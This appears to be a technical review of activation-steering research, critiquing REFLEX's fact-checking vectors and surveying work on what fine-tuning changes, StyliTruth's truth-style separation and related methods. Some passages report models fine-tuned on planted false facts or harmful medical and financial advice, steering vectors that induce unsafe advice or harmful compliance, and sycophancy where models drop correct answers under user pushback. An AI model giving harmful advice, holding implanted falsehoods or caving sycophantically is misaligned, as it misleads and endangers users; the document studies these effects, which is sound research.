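REFLEX applies one vector at a time, choosing the kind that most increases the probability of the correct verdict. In the standard setup, in which both versions explain their verdicts, this was always an inference vector on RAW-FC, while the reported vectors on LIAR-RAW and AVeriTeC were knowledge vectors. The base model's prompt included a few solved examples. With LLaMA-2-7B, inference vectors raised the score on RAW-FC by 4.40 points when those examples came from another dataset and by 1.22 points when they came from RAW-FC itself. Knowledge vectors changed the score by 0.01 on the other two datasets. The team did not report both kinds on the same data, so we can't tell whether inference vectors are better or RAW-FC had more room for improvement.

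The same problem affects the main evidence that the two kinds do different things. Kong and colleagues averaged the explanation ratings by type of vector. Misleadingness was lower with knowledge vectors (1.58 against 1.90), which they link to facts, while informativeness and soundness were higher with inference vectors, which they link to style. But the individual scores show that the first average comes from LIAR-RAW and AVeriTeC, and the second from RAW-FC. Averaging the unsteered models' ratings over the same settings gives a baseline for each:

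| Before → after steering | Knowledge vectors | Inference vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Misleadingness | 1.66 → 1.58 | 1.90 → 1.90 |
| Informativeness | 4.53 → 4.56 | 4.76 → 4.86 |
| Soundness | 4.68 → 4.72 | 4.81 → 4.79 |

Most of the difference existed before steering. The rest partly fits the team's interpretation, because knowledge vectors slightly reduced misleadingness and inference vectors slightly increased informativeness, but soundness moved in the wrong direction. The changes are very small on a five-point scale, and they still come from different datasets.

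### Training with and without evidence

The team also varied what the model received and what it had to write. The scores below are for fine-tuning alone:

| Input and output | LLaMA-2, RAW-FC | LLaMA-2, LIAR-RAW | Qwen-3, RAW-FC | Qwen-3, LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim → verdict | 26.44 | 37.23 | 41.67 | 41.72 |
| Claim and evidence → verdict | 44.85 | 40.21 | 63.17 | 42.29 |
| Claim → verdict and explanation | 60.59 | 43.05 | 58.35 | 46.73 |

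Adding evidence helped in all four columns of the table when the fine-tuned model gave only a verdict. Kong's team nevertheless concludes that evidence is often harmful, and suggests that it adds noise and encourages false statements. Evidence did lower LLaMA-2's scores before fine-tuning, from 35.61 to 27.08 on RAW-FC. Learning to explain usually helped more than adding evidence, but the team did not train a model on RAW-FC or LIAR-RAW with both evidence and explanations, so the table doesn't show whether evidence hurts a model that explains itself.

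Token limits may also have put evidence at a disadvantage. According to the preprint, long evidence often exceeded LLaMA-2's limit of 4,096 tokens. During training on RAW-FC, the team allowed 1,024 tokens for runs with evidence and 4,096 for runs with explanations.

### The angle between the two vectors

The inference and knowledge vectors tended to have negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposing directions. Kong and colleagues consider this consistent with the two vectors capturing distinct aspects of the model. They also report a "divergence amplification effect", in which settings where the directions differed more tended to show larger gains.

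The way they build the vectors could produce the negative similarity without any separation of facts from style. Each probe learns to tell the version that was right from the version that was wrong. For the inference vector, the fine-tuned version was right, and for the knowledge vector, the base model was. Let c be whatever goes with being correct and g the general difference between the fine-tuned version and the base model, including tone and format. Then, roughly:

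IV ≈ c + g

KV ≈ c − g

If c has length 1, g has length 2 and the two are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between c + g and c − g is (1 − 4)/(1 + 4) = −0.6, even though both vectors contain the same c. This is an approximation because a probe is not exactly a difference of averages, but it shows that a negative similarity may only mean that fine-tuning changed a lot besides correctness.

The link with the size of the gain is also weak evidence because it rests on comparing a few curves for two models, with no correlation reported. Qwen-3 had the smaller differences in direction and gained less, at most 1.04 points on RAW-FC in the standard setup. A larger g could also explain this, because it means fine-tuning changed the model more.

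The largest differences in direction came from pairing the base model's verdicts without explanations with the fine-tuned model's verdicts with explanations. Those vectors raised a verdict-only LLaMA-2 model's score on RAW-FC from 26.44 to 34.01 (+7.57 points). This is still below the base model's 35.61 and close to the score expected from random guessing among three equally common labels. The same kind of vector added 1.58 points when it steered the model that writes explanations, less than the 4.40 from the standard pairing.

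### Separation or a general gain in accuracy

Better verdicts and better explanations could come from REFLEX separating facts from style, but any intervention that made the model more accurate could also produce both, since a model that reaches the right verdict is less likely to argue for something false. Kong's team found a strong correlation (−0.85) between macro-F1 and misleadingness across settings, which is consistent with either possibility.

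The most useful controls in the paper change how the probe divides the examples. One contrasts the base model with the fine-tuned version regardless of which was right, and another contrasts correct with incorrect verdicts regardless of which version gave them. The two columns below differ in the source of the example claims in the base model's prompt, which affects where the two versions disagree.

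| LLaMA-2 on RAW-FC, macro-F1 | Examples from another dataset | Examples from RAW-FC |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.59 | 60.59 |
| REFLEX | 64.99 | 61.81 |
| Base against fine-tuned | 64.47 | 60.67 |
| Correct against incorrect | 61.66 | 58.06 |

In the setup that produced the headline result, ignoring correctness lowered the score by 0.52 points, or about one test claim. A direction that runs from one version of the model to the other, without separating facts from style, therefore gave most of the gain. REFLEX's advantage was larger in the other setup, at 1.14 points, but that is only about two claims. On LIAR-RAW, with examples from another dataset, the correct-versus-incorrect contrast scored highest, at 43.95, compared with 42.77 for REFLEX.

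The poor RAW-FC results for correct versus incorrect are the best support for treating the two groups of claims separately. But this control doesn't isolate truth. The fine-tuned version was correct in 83% of the 622 disagreement examples, so if the team pooled them, a probe could do well by recognising the fine-tuned version's activations.

The paper does not test a random direction of the same length. With 256 combinations to choose from, the best random vector might also add a few points, and knowing how many would make REFLEX's gain of 4.40 points easier to interpret. The team also did not build a vector from claims on which both versions gave the same verdict. Such a vector would contain the general changes in tone and format but no change of verdict. If it worked as well as REFLEX, the disagreement examples would be unnecessary.

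A direct test of whether steering separates style from factual content would hold the claims fixed and vary the style, as in the earlier table of plain and ornate answers about Jupiter and Saturn. For REFLEX, that means comparing the claims in each explanation before and after steering to see whether an inference vector changes any names, dates or figures. Macro-F1 can't show this because it is calculated only from the verdicts.

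## What fine-tuning changes: evidence from outputs and from activations

Kong and colleagues interpret their inference vector as reasoning style. They draw on the idea, which predates REFLEX, that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model writes, while its knowledge comes from pretraining. If so, subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned version's should give something close to a style vector.

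### Comparing the two versions word by word

Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a good assistant. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that this kind of training may simply teach a model which format to use with people. Their evidence was indirect, so Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base models with their chatbot versions token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*.

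They had the chatbot answer a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the chatbot's answer so far, and checked how highly the base model ranked the chatbot's next token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and the chatbot's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions. The tokens at shifted positions were mostly words such as "However", "Thank", "Here" and "sorry". In one answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about the breed's weight and length were unshifted. The shifts were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Three pairs of models, each with about 7 billion parameters, gave similar results.

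Lin and colleagues also found that a prompt can supply much of the style. They gave base models a system prompt and three fixed examples written in the style of an assistant. Without fine-tuning, these models matched or beat chatbots such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat on a set of 1,000 instructions.

This is good evidence that chatbot training changes few words, but counting words is a poor way to measure a change in content. Suppose a chatbot writes a 20-token answer that names Saturn as the largest planet, where the base model would have written "Jupiter". If the other 19 tokens match, 95% of the positions are unshifted, but the answer is false. A single changed word could also reverse the verdict in fact-checking, since the verdict may be only one word.

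The base model also bases each prediction on what the chatbot has already written. Once the chatbot has written "I cannot", the base model will probably continue with a refusal too, so the comparison may record only one or two shifted tokens even though the whole answer has changed. Lin's team concludes from the same effect that the base model must already have the knowledge, because it can fluently produce the right answer when given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

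*Nudging* (2024) repeats the comparison on other models, including Llama-2-70B and Gemma-2-27B, and reports that the base and fine-tuned versions disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. If the same is true of whole verdicts, REFLEX's disagreement examples will tend to be claims the base model was uncertain about, and a probe trained on them may learn confidence along with correctness.

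### When wording affects the answer

Purely stylistic changes can make a model more accurate. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the part of a chatbot's training that it classes as superficial and adds only that part to the base model. This mostly changed words that organise an answer, such as an opening "To find" or a "Therefore" where the base model would have written "The". The model then worked through problems in numbered steps, and according to the paper, this structure made correct answers more consistent.

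A model that writes out its steps can use them to reach its conclusion. A vector that changed only the opening words could therefore raise a truthfulness score without adding or correcting knowledge.

Fine-tuning for reasoning may change a model more deeply than fine-tuning for conversation does. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews the token comparisons and argues that reasoning ability might be less superficial than they suggest. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats Lin's test on models trained for reasoning with two different methods. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers, changed the base model's token rankings much more than GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own successful answers. Much of the change from supervised fine-tuning seemed to affect the content and presentation of the model's answers as well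 as its reasoning.

That conclusion comes from looking at which words shifted, so it is only suggestive. But it is relevant because REFLEX also uses supervised fine-tuning, on human-written explanations.

### Facts from pretraining and facts added later

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) introduced a way to vary the amount of pretraining and the amount of fine-tuning separately. The method, emulated fine-tuning, measures how fine-tuning changed a small model's predictions and applies the same change to a large base model:

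p(token) ∝ p_large base × (p_small fine-tuned / p_small base)

Suppose that only two next tokens are possible, "Ah" and "Jupiter". Fine-tuning raised the small model's probability of "Ah" from 10% to 40%, a factor of 4, and lowered "Jupiter" from 90% to 60%, a factor of two thirds. If the large base model gives "Ah" 5% and "Jupiter" 95%, multiplying by these factors gives 0.20 and 0.63. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives "Ah" a probability of 24% and "Jupiter" 76%. This makes the ornate opening more likely without fine-tuning the large model.

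Combining a large base model with a small fine-tuned one in this way achieved most of the gain in factual accuracy that comes from fine-tuning the large model. More generally, scaling up pretraining mainly improved factuality, while scaling up fine-tuning mainly improved helpfulness. This supports the idea that knowledge comes from pretraining. But fine-tuning also changes the factual content of answers by making them more accurate, which was the experiment's starting point.

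Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate when the training data contains facts that the model doesn't know. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the proportion of such facts in a set of questions that a model was fine-tuned to answer from memory. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones, but as it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate, or give false answers, rose linearly. The paper concludes that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it more efficiently.

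Later research, as reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), suggests two ways the damage might spread. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model is given an unfamiliar question, it imitates the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that specific newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

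*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, gives the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can teach facts effectively. The researchers collected 1,000 facts about events after the training cutoff of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and turned each one into 20 differently worded question-and-answer conversations. Before fine-tuning, the model answered about 6% of new questions on these facts correctly, because it could infer some of them from earlier events. After fine-tuning, it answered 93% correctly.

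The model also hallucinated more. The researchers had predicted this because, for the model, a true fact absent from its earlier training data is much like an invented one. Training it to state such facts may therefore make it more likely to state invented ones too.

They then tried to reduce the hallucination by steering, and measured it with a judge model that scored 200 answers to 20 test questions. Steering the model after training until hallucination fell back to its original level cut accuracy on the new facts from 93% to 37% and substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When they steered during training instead, the model kept 79% accuracy on the new facts and nearly all of its MMLU score.

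When steering removed hallucination, the model also lost more than half of the facts it had just learned, which would be unexpected if hallucination were only a matter of style. One explanation is that the hallucination direction is entangled with recall of the new facts. But the fall in MMLU score suggests that steering also damaged the model more generally, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

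The effect depends on the training data. In the same study, fine-tuning the model on ordinary medical data did not increase hallucination. So the claim that fine-tuning changes style and leaves knowledge alone seems roughly right for a chatbot trained on familiar material, but wrong for a model trained on many facts it has never seen. Fact-checking data is probably closer to the second case, because explanations of disputed claims are full of names, dates and events that a 7-billion-parameter model may not know.

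### Reading a difference vector as words

Token comparisons show which words change, but a steering vector acts on activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Julian Minder and colleagues developed the Activation Difference Lens to find out what a model-difference vector contains. They start with the average differences on web texts described earlier, one vector for each of the first five tokens. Since these texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, any sign of the training topic must come from something the fine-tuned version adds regardless of its input.

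The logit lens is one of two tools used to turn each vector into words. A model's final step normally converts the last layer's activations into a score for every token. The logit lens applies that step directly to the vector, and the highest-scoring tokens give a rough idea of what the vector represents.

The other tool, Patchscope, gives the model a short prompt in which each item repeats, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. The researchers replace the middle-layer activation at the question mark with a multiple of the vector and record which tokens the model predicts next. Because the example words can leak into the predictions, they use three sets of examples and keep only tokens that rank highly for all three. A judge model then selects the multiple that produces the most coherent set of words.

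Minder's team applied the method to 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty versions had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Another six had learned to play a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word. The last had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

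These are three of the results, with the grade that an automated investigator earned for working out what each model had learned:

| Training data | Words read from the vector | Grade (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists that instil a love of cats | cat, tiger, kitty | 5 |
| Risky financial advice | stocks, options, investments | 5 |
| False facts about baking cakes | culinary, masterful, science | 3 |

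Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning at the best of the five token positions. A judge model that was given the training objective labeled the tokens, and it labeled more of them relevant than two alternative judges did. With all three judges, the difference vectors still produced many more relevant tokens than the average activations of the base or the fine-tuned model alone.

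The automated investigator was a GPT-5 agent. It received the word lists and the steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts, and could ask both versions up to five questions. Competing agents saw only unsteered answers but could ask up to 50 questions. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the broad subject or purpose of the training, and a grade of 4 or 5 required much more specific information.

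| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Vector results and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No vector results and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The vectors were clearly informative, but more about the subject than about particular claims. For a model trained on false baking advice, "cake baking" was enough for a grade of 2, while higher grades required details such as the incorrect oven temperature. The grading requirements differed for other kinds of training, so the gap between 82% and 24% is only a rough indication.

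Steering gave a similar mixture. In response to the same joke request that led the cake model to write a baking manual, the model trained on risky financial advice wrote something like an advertisement for high-growth stocks, which matched its training data in both subject and sales pitch. Minder and colleagues measured the resemblance with an embedding model, which represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Steered answers were much closer to the training data than unsteered ones. A match in either subject or format can raise this similarity score, so it doesn't show how much of each the vector contains.

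The trace was slightly stronger when the team fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. The words were easiest to read from the last layer, but steering worked best from the middle layer.

### Why the training topic dominates

Minder's team attributes the trace to overfitting, in which a model learns patterns in its training set that don't hold elsewhere. If every training text is about cakes, the model can predict those texts slightly better by always giving cake-related words a higher probability, whatever the input.

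To test this, they removed the lean and measured how well the model still predicted text. At each token, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lay along the difference vector δ with the corresponding part of the base model's activation:

h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

The matrix P keeps the component of an activation along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. If δ points along the first of two axes, and the base activation is (1, 3) and the fine-tuned activation is (5, 2), then the result is (1, 2), with the first number from the base model and the second from the fine-tuned version.

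In all three tested models trained on false facts, replacing this direction made predictions worse on the training documents. On ordinary web text, it improved predictions for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, as we would expect if the bias was due to overfitting. Gemma 3 got slightly worse on web text, but replacing other directions had a comparable effect on it, so that result is little evidence for or against overfitting.

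If uniform training data causes the activation bias, more varied data should weaken it. Minder's team kept the 40,000 documents containing false facts and mixed in different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding just 4,000 web texts made the bias much weaker. With 40,000, none of the agents averaged a grade above 2, and with 80,000, steered text was hardly closer to the training documents than unsteered text.

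The experiments also tested whether the models still believed the false facts, using multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a task in which the model judged whether a true or a false account was more likely. In Llama 3.2 1B, belief in the false facts fell along with the trace. This trade-off was much weaker in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, which could retain much of the false information while the average vector lost most of its connection to the topic.

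This suggests that the average difference leaves out much of what a model learns about particular facts, since a fact about oven temperatures only needs to affect text about ovens. Results from the bad-advice models also support this, because mixing in ordinary conversations weakened the readable trace but reduced harmful behaviour only slightly.

Broader fine-tuning left much weaker traces. Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their chatbot versions and found no clear trace of the fine-tuning. One vector produced several relevant-looking words, but they were Chinese phrases such as "on the basis of", and the team could not tell whether these were typical of the training data. Fine-tuning an image-and-text model on biomedical, food or satellite images left a weak trace.

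The absence of a clear trace in chatbots is compatible with the token comparison, which found consistent stylistic changes. A change that matters mainly when the model is about to begin an answer might barely appear in the opening tokens of a web page. Minder's team also didn't have the chatbots' real training data and used another conversation dataset instead. Their method failed to find chat style, but the difference between the versions may still contain it.

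### A direction that changed the score more than the answers

An exploratory experiment from August 2026 tested whether a model-difference vector could make a model give bad medical advice that it did not otherwise give. The experimenter ran medical questions through a base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a LoRA version of it trained on bad advice. After averaging the differences between their activations without selecting examples, the experimenter added the resulting vector to the base model's activations at layer 15, scaled to half their typical size.

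The first test was multiple choice. It subtracted the model's raw score for an unsafe answer from its score for a safe one, so a positive margin meant that the model favoured the safe answer. Adding the direction reduced the margin from +25.1 to −0.2, which by this measure eliminated the model's preference for safe answers. A random direction of the same size reduced the margin only to +19.9.

The written answers changed far less. A judge model, which did not know how each answer had been produced, rated the answers to 15 questions:

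| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Base model plus the direction | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Base model plus a random direction | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned version | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned version minus the direction | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The model still gave nine safe answers out of 15 after the score margin disappeared. The real direction led to only one more unsafe answer than the random direction. Removing the direction from the fine-tuned version helped somewhat more, but five answers were still unsafe.

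These results don't support a firm conclusion, because they come from one training run and a single judge, and a difference of one or three answers in 15 could easily be chance. They are still a useful warning for evaluating steering, since a vector can strongly change a model's choice between two prepared answers without making it write the corresponding claims itself.

A second repair, copying in the outputs of 17 attention heads from the base model, worked much better than removing the direction. On 36 questions, the fine-tuned version gave three safe answers. Removing the direction raised this to ten, and copying in the head outputs raised it to 27, close to the base model's 30. Unlike the direction, those outputs change with every token, which fits the earlier argument that a fixed vector handles changes to particular claims poorly. But the experimenter also chose the 17 heads by searching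 for ones that improved medical answers, which gave this method another advantage.

### What an unselected vector contains

The evidence suggests that a model-difference vector from narrow fine-tuning carries both style and subject matter, but less of the specific factual content. Minder's group saw this informally when they added such vectors to a base model that had never learned the false facts about cakes. The model began writing "scientific" documents about cake baking, but without the false facts.

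The mixture also depends on how researchers build and use the vector. Cao and colleagues found that vectors from a narrow fine-tune can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects while introducing less of the training topic than the fine-tuned model does. A vector can therefore contain a general tendency as well as a topic and a format. "Style" is not a very good name for a tendency that changes which claims or advice a model gives.

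The overfitting account predicts a different balance for a fact-checking model than for the one in the cake example. Snopes checks claims about many subjects, so training on RAW-FC should not bias a model much towards any one of them. The training texts do share the form of a fact-check: a verdict, a sceptical tone and an explanation that leads to the verdict. An unselected vector from that model would probably contain mostly this form, along with any general tendency to believe or doubt claims. It could improve verdicts by making the model reason more like a fact-checker, or by making it call more claims false when most of the difficult ones are false. Only the first would be a change in reasoning style, and a higher verdict score alone would not show which had happened.

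## Whether truth and style have separate directions inside a model

The difference between two versions of a model contains everything that fine-tuning changed, so it is hard to find separate directions for truth and style in it. It is easier to give one model pairs of texts that differ only in truth or only in style. *StyliTruth* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to investigate why models steered towards an old-fashioned style begin to give false answers. For example, when asked which birds can add up numbers as well as humans, a model steered to write like Shakespeare said that the parrot, the magpie and the canary had some skill at it.

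### Finding the heads that respond to truth and to style

Each style pair has one question and two answers with the same meaning, one in ordinary prose and one in a literary style. The team used 3,998 English pairs in the style of Shakespeare and 4,089 Chinese pairs in the style of the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. The truth pairs come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Each of the 2,312 truth pairs combines a question with one true and one false answer. ChatGPT-4o translated them into Chinese.

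Shen and colleagues ran every question and answer through the model and recorded each attention head's activation at the last token. For each head, they trained one probe to tell literary answers from ordinary ones and another to tell true answers from false ones. They tested the probes on a fifth of the pairs, held out from training, and selected the heads whose probes were most accurate for each property. Some heads were selected for both. Those selected for truth were mostly in the middle layers, while those selected for style were spread over the whole model.

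They then computed two differences of means in every head, one for style and one for truth, and measured the absolute cosine similarity between them. The similarity was higher on average in heads sensitive to both properties than in the other heads (t = 2.71, p = 0.01, d = 0.64). Here d is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions, a value of 0.64 means that a random head sensitive to both properties will have a higher similarity than a random head from the other group about two times in three, so many individual heads don't fit the pattern.

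Some of this gap would appear even if truth and style had no special connection. In a head that barely responds to style, the average style difference is mostly noise, and a noisy direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to almost any other direction, so only heads that respond to both properties can show a clear overlap.

The team also compared the style direction in one head with the truth direction in another and found them nearly perpendicular. They take this as a reason to steer different heads without any correction. But each head has its own coordinates, and a separate output matrix maps them into the residual stream. Suppose the style direction in head 1 is (1, 0) and the truth direction in head 2 is (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. If head 1's output matrix changes nothing and head 2's swaps the two entries, both directions become (1, 0) in the residual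 stream. The comparison can't rule this out because it uses the directions before the output matrices are applied.

### Removing the shared part

For heads that appear on both lists, StyliTruth removes the part of the truth direction that lies along the style direction. If s is a style direction of length 1 and t is the truth direction, the cleaned truth direction is

t⊥ = t − (t·s)s

Take s = (1, 0) and t = (−0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of −0.6. Steering towards the style then also moves the model away from truth. The formula gives

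t⊥ = (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

which is perpendicular to s. Rescaled to length 1, it is (0, 1).

Now suppose that we steer by 2 along the style direction. The activation moves by (2, 0), and its position along the original truth direction changes by 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2. We can undo that loss with either version of the truth direction:

| | Total shift | Change in style | Change along t |
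|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | (2, 0) | 2 | −1.2 |
| Style plus 1.2 of the original truth direction | (1.28, 0.96) | 1.28 | 0 |
| Style plus 1.5 of the cleaned truth direction | (2, 1.5) | 2 | 0 |

The projection lets us add a truth vector to make up the loss of truth caused by the style vector, without weakening the style. The projection alone doesn't protect truth, because the style vector is unchanged and still lowers truth by 1.2. Adding the truth vector also increases the length of the total shift from 1.6 to 2.5, and large shifts can damage a model's output in other ways.

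StyliTruth works with many directions at once. It collects the style differences from all the pairs in a head and applies singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular axes along which the differences are largest. It keeps the top K axes as the style subspace, with K = 64 in the best setup. If V holds these axes as columns, the matrix that removes them is

P⊥ = I − VVᵀ

The method multiplies every truth difference by P⊥ and finds the K largest axes of what remains. These axes form the truth subspace and are perpendicular to every style axis the method kept.

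Shen and colleagues argue that this discards a negligible share of the truth signal, about K/d, where d is the number of entries in the activation. They don't give d, but an attention head commonly has 128 entries, which would make K/d one half. The estimate also assumes that the truth differences don't tend to lie in the style subspace. The method exists because in these heads they do, so the real loss could easily be more than K/d.

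As evidence that the separation works, the team plotted activations from literary and ordinary answers inside the truth subspace. The two groups were apart before the projection and largely overlapped afterwards. This overlap is close to guaranteed, because the projection removes the main axes on which the groups differ. It does not show whether answers become more accurate.

### A strength for each token

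The method also sets a new steering strength for every token and every axis. For axis vᵢ, the strength is

λᵢ = (σᵢ/d) × κᵢ × γ

Here σᵢ measures how large the differences between pairs are along that axis, and γ is a setting that the researcher chooses. The middle term is the distance still to go:

κᵢ = (ā⁺ − a)·vᵢ

where ā⁺ is the average activation for answers with the desired property and a is the current activation. If the average Shakespearean answer sits at 5 on some axis and the current token is at 2, then κ is 3. A token already at 5 gets no push, and one at 7 gets pulled back by 2. The result is therefore not a fixed steering vector.

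### Results and costs

The main tests used Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The style score multiplies three fractions, for how recognisable the style is, how well the answer keeps the original meaning, and how fluent it is, so even good text scores low. For truthfulness, GPT-4o was instructed to ignore style and judge whether each answer was correct and whether it was helpful. The table gives the share of answers judged both correct and helpful.

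| Method | Shakespeare: style score | Shakespeare: true and helpful | Red Chamber: style score | Red Chamber: true and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Steer | 0.062 | 24% | 0.014 | 60% |
| Vector prompt | 0.183 | 8% | 0.153 | 22% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 0.121 | 14% | 0.100 | 29% |
| Inference-time intervention | 0.188 | 19% | 0.077 | 10% |
| DRESS | 0.204 | 33% | 0.105 | 31% |
| StyliTruth | 0.219 | 39% | 0.155 | 50% |

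LM-Steer's 60% truthfulness is misleading because the method hardly changed the style. Among the methods that did change it, StyliTruth had the highest truthfulness in both languages. Its harmonic mean of style and truthfulness scores beat the best competitor's by 11% for Shakespeare and 31% for the Chinese novel.

Every truthfulness score in this comparison is a multiple of 1/72, which suggests the test had only 72 questions. If so, StyliTruth's lead over DRESS was four answers for Shakespeare and 14 for the Chinese novel. StyliTruth also had the best combined score on three smaller models, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, which makes luck a less likely explanation. However, Contrastive Activation Addition's results on the Chinese novel are identical to four decimal places for the 14-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, so one row is probably a copying error.

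Comparing StyliTruth with DRESS doesn't isolate the projection. DRESS steers only for style, whereas StyliTruth also steers for truth, with directions built from the same benchmark that supplies the test questions. The team's own variants, tested on the Chinese novel, are more informative:

| Variant | Style score | True and helpful |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.004 | 68% |
| Style and truth, without the projection | 0.110 | 32% |
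| Style and truth, without token-level strengths | 0.108 | 20% |
| Full method | 0.155 | 50% |

Without the projection, steering for truth brought the model to 32%, barely above the 31% that DRESS reached with no truth steering. With the projection, it reached 50%, and the style score also improved. This is the paper's best evidence that overlap between the two directions harms results. Setting the strength for each token had an even larger effect, but it is unrelated to whether the directions are perpendicular.

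Steering without the projection lowered truthfulness by 36 percentage points, and the projection recovered only half of that loss. A user who wants the literary style still loses about a quarter of the answers that would have been true and helpful. The method also needs two labelled datasets and a search over the number of heads and two steering strengths. All the scores fell as the team steered more heads, and too much truth steering lowered the combined score.

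In one published example, the StyliTruth model still gave a false answer despite the correction. The question was what medieval scholars thought about the shape of the Earth, and the output was that they generally believed it was flat. Educated people in the Middle Ages knew that the Earth was round, and the belief that they didn't is one of the misconceptions TruthfulQA was designed to catch.

### What the labelled pairs hold constant

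REFLEX selects examples for its inference and knowledge vectors by disagreement between the base model and its fine-tuned version. This method keeps the claim the same within each pair of answers but lets nearly everything else vary. The answers may differ in length, tone and order, and the two versions' activations come from different weights.

In a labelled style pair, both answers have the same meaning, so they don't differ in correctness. In a truth pair, both answers address the same question and, according to Shen and colleagues, share their style, logic and length. One set of weights processes all the texts, so the results can't reflect a general difference between the base and fine-tuned versions. Such a difference could account for the negative similarity between REFLEX's two vectors.

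The truth pairs probably isolate truth less cleanly than the style pairs isolate style. The true answer to the question about birds is that there is no evidence any of them can do it, while a false answer names a bird. If many true answers are denials, the truth direction will partly represent denial, which is a matter of tone as well as content. The false answers also tend to be popular beliefs, so the direction may partly reflect how familiar a claim is.

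A researcher could combine the two approaches by building a style subspace from labelled pairs, removing it from an inference vector, and checking whether the vector still improves verdicts. If the improvement disappeared, that would support interpreting the vector as style, at least for the kind of style in the pairs. Kong and colleagues did not run this test.

### Taking the facts out before building the vector

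Another way to keep facts out of a style vector is to remove them from the text used to compute it. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya, 2026) applies this to customer support. Its contrasting examples use placeholders, such as a generic label in place of a product's name, so the vector for an empathetic tone contains no information about a particular order or customer. When a real message arrives, the system replaces its details with the same placeholders, steers the model while it writes a reply, and then puts the real values back into the reply.

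One study compared the full system with steering alone on 100 cases, using LLaMA-2-7B-chat and an empathetic tone. None of the style scores differed significantly. The average share of the customer's details that appeared word for word in the reply rose from 0% with steering alone to 0.56% with the full system. With seven or eight details per message, this is about four details across the 100 replies. The increase was statistically significant but tiny, and most replies still left out the facts that the system was supposed to preserve.

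The experiment only tests the effect of hiding the details in the customer's message. Both conditions used the same style vector, so the experiment doesn't test whether removing facts gives a purer one. Placeholders protect names and numbers, but a reply can still say that an order has shipped when it hasn't.

Researchers don't have to decide in advance what counts as a fact if they split the steering vector after building it. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) match each activation from one set of texts with the most similar activation from the other set and take the difference between the two. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few reusable parts. To interpret each part, they steer with it and ask a language model what changed.

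Researchers extracted the parts of an "unsafe" steering vector related to refusing requests, and removing those parts changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. They also cite an earlier finding that steering with a "happiness" vector can make a model comply with harmful requests, so a direction labelled as a mood can also affect which requests a model accepts.

### Being accurate and standing firm

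Truthfulness may involve more than one direction. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied how models respond when a user challenges a correct answer with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma-3-4B switched to a wrong answer in 40.7% of these cases, and Llama-3.2-3B in 51.7%.

Probes were trained on attention heads to distinguish conversations in which the model gave in from those in which it did not. Steering away from giving in lowered the rate to 34.4% for Gemma and 25.0% for Llama. A random direction raised Gemma's rate to 45.1% but lowered Llama's to 42.7%, so part of Llama's improvement may not depend on which direction is used.

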